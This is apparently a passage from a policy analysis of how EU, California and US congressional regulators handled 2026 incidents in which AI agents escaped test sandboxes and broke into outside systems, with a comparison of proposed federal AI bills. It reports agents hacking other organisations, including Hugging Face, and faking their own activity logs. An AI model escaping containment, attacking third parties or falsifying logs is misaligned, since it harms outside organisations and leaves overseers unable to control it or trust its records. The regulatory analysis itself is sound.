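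The first test came almost at once, in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had reached the internet and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

The European Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the requests in October and said they covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission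 also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the European Union.

The Commission could ask these questions even though no rule specifically mentioned escaped agents. Both companies replied. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

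By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. That is a reasonable time to build a case that could end in a large fine and an appeal, but it would be far too long if the Commission needed to stop agents that were still at large.

### Whether the AI Act covers a test

The Commission may be unable to punish the companies because lawyers dispute whether the act applies (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same question about models that escape a testing environment.

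The lawyers rely on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. On their reading, a company's duties begin when it releases a model in Europe, so the Commission cannot fine it for a badly run experiment on an unreleased model, however much damage the experiment does.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The act's wording gives this some support, because a provider of a model with systemic risk must assess the risks that may come from developing it, as well as from selling and using it. That duty would mean little if everything that happened during development were exempt.

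The research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This limit helps the Commission only a little, because it applies to tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and the companies had meant to keep these tests closed.

Whether the exemption for work done before sale applies may depend on which models took part in the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports OpenAI's statement that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A provider cannot easily rely on the exemption for a model that was already on sale in Europe when the test took place. The lawyers have the stronger case if the model was unreleased.

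A court ruling that internal tests are exempt would also weaken the Commission's power to request information. A request under the AI Act must state its legal basis, so a company could refuse the next one about an internal test. The Commission could still use the information it had already gathered to argue for a change in the law, but it would again depend on companies to volunteer facts about their most capable models.

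### California's reporting channel

California faced the same incidents with a narrower law. Under SB 53, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which assigned the work to its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. That centre has coordinated the state's response to cyberattacks since 2018, so California did not have to create a new office.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs companies and the public to a secure portal for reporting critical safety incidents. Large developers also use it to submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months, unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing. A company on the standard schedule should have sent at least three by October 2026.

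The office does not appear to have published how many reports or summaries it has received. SB 53 does not require the office's first annual report on incidents until 2027. The law's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports and summaries from public records requests. The office may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but even legislators may receive redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025).

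At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, asked whether any reports had come in through the portal (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, who runs the office's homeland security division, gave no number but said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold for a report. He had already told the committee that the state knew about the summer's incidents through voluntary disclosure rather than a legal duty to report.

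Because the reports are confidential, this silence is hard to interpret. The office may have received none because nothing reportable happened, or because companies failed to report. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Why the break-ins did not count

SB 53 lists the kinds of incident that companies must report. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in to a company's servers by AI agents that hurts nobody will usually meet neither test.

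Legislators chose this limit. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that weakened the bill, including one that narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. California had therefore decided that companies need not report warnings like the incidents of 2026. Another amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations appears in a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring, and applies only to evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, citing outside investigators, reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

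A regulator could have argued that this deception was reportable if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow did not discuss that reporting category at the hearing. An office with more experience applying the law might have tested whether the category applied, or at least explained why it did not.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since a small team could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. But these incidents were unusual, and Snow described them as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into outsiders' working systems by themselves.

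Even the companies were open to strengthening the law. At the hearing, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, asked whether legislators should lower the threshold for covered models, because one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. Two weeks later, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

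### Staff, procedures and action

In August, seven months after the law took effect, the centre was still writing its procedures for responding to an extreme AI risk. The state has not said how many people read AI reports. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study, says California must decide early how to sort and prioritise these reports.

Michael Chen, a co-author of *Trust but Verify*, joined the office, but two other contributors went to AI companies, which illustrates how hard it is for a state to recruit. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also worked on the registry proposals of 2023 and 2024, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI.

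California did act after the summer's incidents. The centre briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into OpenAI. In November the state published its recommendations for stronger rules. According to the Governor, four outside experts advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed a registry that could suspend models, and Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute. Reich's role is a small example of expertise from one government's AI body reaching another government.

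No public evidence connects any of these actions to a report that SB 53 required. The information came from the companies' own announcements. The law may have helped indirectly, by giving the state a reason to call the companies in and a team to deal with them.

Bauer-Kahan thought those announcements were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. But they were incomplete. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let the outside investigators examine a period of only 18 days, and that the investigators agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A company that discloses one incident voluntarily may not disclose another. The public learned from Reuters in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May.

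Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the OpenAI incident. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by about two years. If they are right, California lost valuable time when Governor Newsom vetoed the stronger bill. This does not support the lock-in claim, because SB 53 did not yet exist.

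### Which links from report to action have worked

The table gives the public evidence on each step between a company's report and government action.

| Step | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials receive information | Hundreds of filings, from services open to the public | Replies to questions about two companies' incidents | No public count of reports or summaries |
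| Staff learn to use it | Regulators added tests and a second filing | Too early to tell | Procedures unfinished in August 2026 |
| Officials recognise danger | Tests look mainly for forbidden content | Companies' announcements came first | Companies' announcements came first |
| Law allows action | Regulators can reportedly hold back a launch | Fines and market limits, disputed for internal tests | Penalties for breaking SB 53, but no power to stop a model |
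| Officials act | Enforcement over content and labels | Requests for information, with investigations planned | State investigation after a voluntary disclosure |

Of the three, China has completed the most steps, but to address a danger other than catastrophic risk. Its officials collected information, found it inadequate, demanded better information and reportedly made a launch depend on it. This is good evidence that a government can build on a registry, but much weaker evidence that the same registry would help against catastrophic risk, because the CAC has not tried to use it that way.

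The European Union has shown that officials can use a general power to request information to ask about events the law doesn't list. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets companies withhold anything outside its list. But the Commission learned of the incidents it asked about because the companies had published them. An information power therefore works best alongside a broad duty to report, so that officials know when to ask.

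All three laws are weakest before a company releases a model, which is when the agents escaped. China's rules exempt models that nobody offers to the public, the European exemption may cover tests before release, and California mostly requires reports only after someone has been hurt. The main exception is that California also requires regular summaries of risks from internal use. The state could have learned from a good summary in the spring that agents were behaving strangely inside a company, since OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. But a company that has made no assessment has nothing to report, as was also true under Biden's reporting duty.

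## Congress in 2026: stronger bills and the fight over state laws

Members of Congress proposed stronger AI rules after the first state laws passed, which suggests that those laws had not used up the political will for regulation. Between June and December 2026, the leading federal proposals moved from requiring published frameworks and private audits to requiring government testing and licences. But Congress had enacted none of them by 4 December. Several would also have stopped states from going further, so even a federal law stronger than California's could block stronger state rules later.

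### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told White House advisers to draft a bill that would replace state rules with a single national framework but leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety.

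The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This plan would have used a modest federal reporting duty to remove stricter state duties. The commission's authority to do this is doubtful because it regulates broadcasting and telecommunications.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the states kept legislating. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and the following July Illinois enacted a law requiring audits. The White House needed Congress to override state laws reliably. Two House members produced a draft bill in June 2026, which *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) described as answering the White House's call for a federal standard.

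### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Much of it concerned jobs, research and cybersecurity. Some of its rules for frontier developers resembled California's. Companies with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework, and developers would have to report critical incidents within 15 days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office also lists a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and fines of up to $1 million a day.

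The draft went further than California on audits. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would license private "independent verification organizations". Each large developer would have to hire one to check whether it followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. A developer could therefore fail because its framework was too weak, which is not a reason to fail an Illinois audit.

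The draft would also have written CAISI into law, authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a spending bill. These terms were the most likely to build capacity, since Winter and Bullock consider recruiting skilled staff the most important step.

In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. A California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data would also have been preempted. State attorneys general could have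 enforced the new federal duties, and states could still have regulated how people use AI.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned the floor set by state laws "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. Industry and labour groups also objected to parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

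### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats.

The bill places heavier duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical incidents and publish facts about each new model. A "large" developer, which has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years, must also publish a framework and have an outside auditor check each year whether the developer follows it. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The spending test covers heavily funded companies sooner than California's $500 million revenue test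 does, but a company with almost no sales would still fall outside the upper tiers.

Officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, which SB 53 does not require. Loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical incident even if nobody died or was injured, so the break-ins by AI agents that California's law did not cover would probably have qualified.

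Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier would treat mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expected its model to cure several diseases could therefore justify a larger risk of mass death than a company with a less useful model. The definition sets no maximum level of risk, however large the benefits.

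The most important addition since June was an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

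None of the state laws contains such a power. But the government would carry the burden of proof, as EPA did when it tried to ban asbestos. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) also describes these orders as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Under that rule, officials could not have used those grounds to justify export controls like the ones that took two Anthropic models off the market in June.

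Some terms were weaker than in the draft. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute threshold by rule but not lower it, although officials are more likely to need to lower it because training becomes more efficient every year. The bill tells the Under Secretary to take efficiency into account, but that instruction has little use if the threshold can only rise. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

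The change of agency matters for the capacity claim because it could have wasted expertise that the government already had. The June draft had CAISI, which had two years of experience with frontier models, license verifiers. The July bill gave that job to an official whose position did not yet exist. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts an unprepared and underpowered office with fewer resources than CAISI would have had. In June, however, the House science committee had advanced a separate bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

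In July, the sponsors also narrowed June's bar on state laws so that it applied only to new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. But the official summary gives no expiry date for the bar. A state could not have required extra information in incident reports on these risks, though it could arguably have let its own officials suspend dangerous models, because the bar does not mention suspension.

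### Senate talks and two other proposals

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). On the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Ted Lieu was also promoting a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

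By mid-September, Stan reports, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It would let a court judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, whereas SB 53 mostly holds a company to the precautions it sets for itself. New York had given up a similar protection to get the RAISE Act signed. The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

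Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill to create a federal board that would have access to new models for 45 days before release. The voluntary period in Trump's June order was 30 days. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September, the same day the White House and the companies announced their voluntary accord.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, objected that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

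Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to suspend a model, and the court would give no deference to the judgement of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

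A company that had lost two products for 18 days on disputed evidence had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Winter and Bullock also worry about officials misusing emergency powers. But a court order takes time. The draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. It gave the Commerce Department no authority to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and it would have overridden the state laws, so any improvement would have needed another act of Congress.

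Hashim makes the lock-in claim about this draft, warning that it could close an unusually good opportunity for legislation and prevent stronger rules. The argument is more persuasive here than against SB 53, because this draft would have removed the main ways of going beyond it. Hashim does credit the draft with better terms than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

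### Bills that leave states free to go further

On 19 November Trahan released revised FRONTIER provisions, this time without Obernolte as a formal partner. The same day Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the bill would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

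Draft text of the SAFE AI Act followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. That puts the burden on the company, as the 1938 drug law did. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

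The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No earlier federal bill had directly addressed the risk from such research. Addressing it requires rules about what companies do internally, long before they release a model.

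Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin 18 months after it became law, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The capacity claim predicts some of that delay when a government has too few trained evaluators and no tested standards. A government that had spent the previous three years collecting reports and hiring people could probably have set a shorter delay.

| Proposal in 2026 | Outside check on the company | Power to stop a model | Effect on state frontier laws |
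|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Licensed private verifiers | Attorneys general ask a court | Overrides them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private auditors, and licensed verifiers for the very largest | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Bars new duties on reporting and audits, with no expiry date in the summary |
| Senate talks, September | Disputed | Government can block unsafe models | Overrides them |
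| Anthropic's draft, October | Private evaluators without licences | Commerce Department must persuade a court | Overrides them and bars state suspensions |
| Revised FRONTIER provisions, November | Private verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | Allows stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act, November and December | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Allows stronger ones |
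| MONITOR Act, December | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Allows stronger ones |

### A permanent ceiling, a three-year ceiling and a floor

A modest federal law is hardest to strengthen when it bars states from going further. Such a ceiling would stop one state from exceeding another's rules, as Illinois did after California acted, and only Congress could then strengthen them. The outcome if Congress does nothing therefore matters more than what its members hope to do later.

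| Form of federal law | What a state could still do | If Congress passes nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ceiling | Regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws, such as those on fraud | The first federal law stays the strictest in the country |
| Three-year ceiling | The same, and prepare stricter laws for the day the ceiling ends | Federal duties continue, and states can add to them |
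| Floor | Require more audits, limit risky releases or create a licence | The strictest large state can raise the standard for everyone |

The entries for the ceilings assume a law that covers AI model development generally, as the June draft did. A narrower ceiling leaves states more room to regulate.

Suppose Congress has a 20% chance, an invented figure, of strengthening its AI law in any two-year term. The chance that it fails to do so in three straight terms is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If that law permanently barred states from setting stricter rules, there would be about an even chance that the original version was still the strictest in the country six years later. An agency with authority to tighten standards could reduce that risk, but only if its leaders wanted to.

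Under the June draft, the preemption of state laws would expire after three years, but the federal duties would remain. If Congress enacted such a law on 1 March 2027 and then did nothing, the federal duties would become a minimum that states could exceed from 1 March 2030. State laws that had been unenforceable should come back into effect unless the states had repealed them. Companies that wanted uniform rules would have to return to Congress before then, and supporters of stricter rules could ask for something in exchange. Chemical companies were in a similar position in the years before 2016, and state laws made them willing to accept a stronger federal act.

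AI could change a lot in those three years, though. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train at the start would take about a twenty-seventh of that by the end, only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. States would be unable to respond during that time.

Congress might also renew the ceiling without strengthening anything. In 1998 it barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. An extension is small enough to attach to a large bill, so an expiry date offers less protection than it seems to.

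Renewal is not automatic either. Disputes over the federal cybersecurity agency have held up long-term renewal of the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. The June draft included an extension of that law to 2035. Companies that rely on a ceiling with an expiry date would have some reason to fear similar delays.

A floor gives states the most freedom but gives companies the least reason to support the bill, since they would take on federal duties and still face further demands from fifty legislatures. A floor may therefore be harder to pass than an equally strict ceiling. For someone worried about catastrophic risk, a strong bill with a three-year ceiling could still be better than no federal law, because it might add an emergency power that no state has. Accepting the same ceiling in exchange for a bill that merely copied SB 53 would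 be a bad trade.

### The argument for one national rule

Supporters of preemption first argue that complying with many state laws at once is costly. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The White House's December 2025 order similarly argued that varying rules are hardest on start-ups and that some states were in effect regulating companies beyond their borders. In early June, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines.

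A better argument for federal standards is competence. The federal government has classified intelligence, secure facilities and a trained testing body, while California's office was still writing its procedures seven months after SB 53 took effect. If three states receive slightly different reports on the same incident, none may have the staff to understand it. Trahan's office argued that standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers belong at the federal level and would work better there.

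Critics can accept much of this and still oppose a federal ceiling on state laws. A federal law can send every report to one national office and spare companies duplicate paperwork while still letting states require stronger safety tests. The concern about start-ups is a weak argument against the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to the largest companies. Those laws also share most of their definitions, so they are less of a patchwork than Houchin suggests. The differences could grow if California adopts its November recommendations and other states choose different standards.

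Carson's main answer was that state legislators had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Steinhauser thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". By that test, the June draft did reasonably well on audits but badly on everything states might have wanted to do about AI development in the next three years, since nobody could say what that would be.

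In response to Anthropic's draft, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, proposed as a compromise that a federal law overriding state safety laws should at least create a system that can change over time. The July FRONTIER Act partly met this condition. It let officials update the requirements for frameworks, but its compute threshold could move in only one direction. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June draft, later endorsed the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan credited feedback such as the group's with strengthening the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

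### Whether the state laws exhausted Congress

The simplest version of the exhaustion claim does not fit this record, because members of Congress kept introducing bills after three large states had acted, and the later bills were stronger. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who helped introduce the act, calling it "only the first step." Several leading sponsors, including Obernolte, Jacobs and Schiff, represent California, where a first law should have done most to reassure people. Their sponsorship is weak evidence against the claim, because most of the companies are also in California.

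The state laws may have created some of the demand for a federal one. Companies and the White House wanted Congress to act largely because states already had. Without that patchwork of state laws, supporters of audits would have had little to offer in exchange. The FRONTIER Act also takes much of its wording from the first state laws, including the 10^26 threshold, the limits of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage, and, nearly unchanged, the description of a model that deceives its developer. Its sponsors copied that structure and added stronger duties.

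Alarming events could instead explain why the bills have become more ambitious. In a letter on 16 September, ten House members led by Trahan and Beyer asked House leaders for urgent legislation and described recent incidents as "warning shots" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The letter followed attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Jacobs released the SAFE AI Act outline, she also cited models that had escaped from tests. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), published the same day as the letter, reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly.

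The FRONTIER Act already contained its emergency power in a text dated 22 July. The next day, Houchin said that a model had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". The sponsors had probably decided on the power before that incident became public, because nobody is likely to have drafted a system of provisional orders, hearings and appeals in two or three days. Concern about Claude Mythos may have influenced them, as may criticism of the June draft.

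The election is a third possible explanation for the November bills. Democrats won control of Congress in early November, and about two weeks later Trahan published provisions that no longer overrode stronger state laws. A sponsor who expects more influence in January has less reason to make concessions in November. If this explains the change, the later bills show that their sponsors expected a friendlier legislature and are little evidence of whether anyone had become more concerned.

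A bill also shows only what its sponsors want. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors, while the stronger proposals of November and December had only one in total, on the SAFE AI Act. The legislators whose votes decide whether a bill passes may have changed their views much less than the people who write bills, and neither chamber had passed any of these proposals by 4 December. If the state laws had made moderate legislators slightly less interested in stronger ones, bills written by enthusiasts would not reveal it.

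To test for that loss of interest, researchers could follow members who had never sponsored an AI bill. They could compare how often these members attended hearings, cosponsored bills and met advocates before and after their state passed a law, and make the same comparison for members from states without one. National events such as the Hugging Face attacks would affect both groups, so a drop only among members from states with laws would suggest that those laws had satisfied them. Only three states have passed laws so far, so the result would depend heavily on California and New York.

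The executive branch was also becoming more demanding. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, a licensing law would now be a smaller step than in June, when Trump's order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

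Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, so a sponsor of strict rules is more likely to control the agenda. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass, so a bill will probably need Republican support. Overriding state laws is the concession that the White House has wanted since before the RAISE Act was signed.
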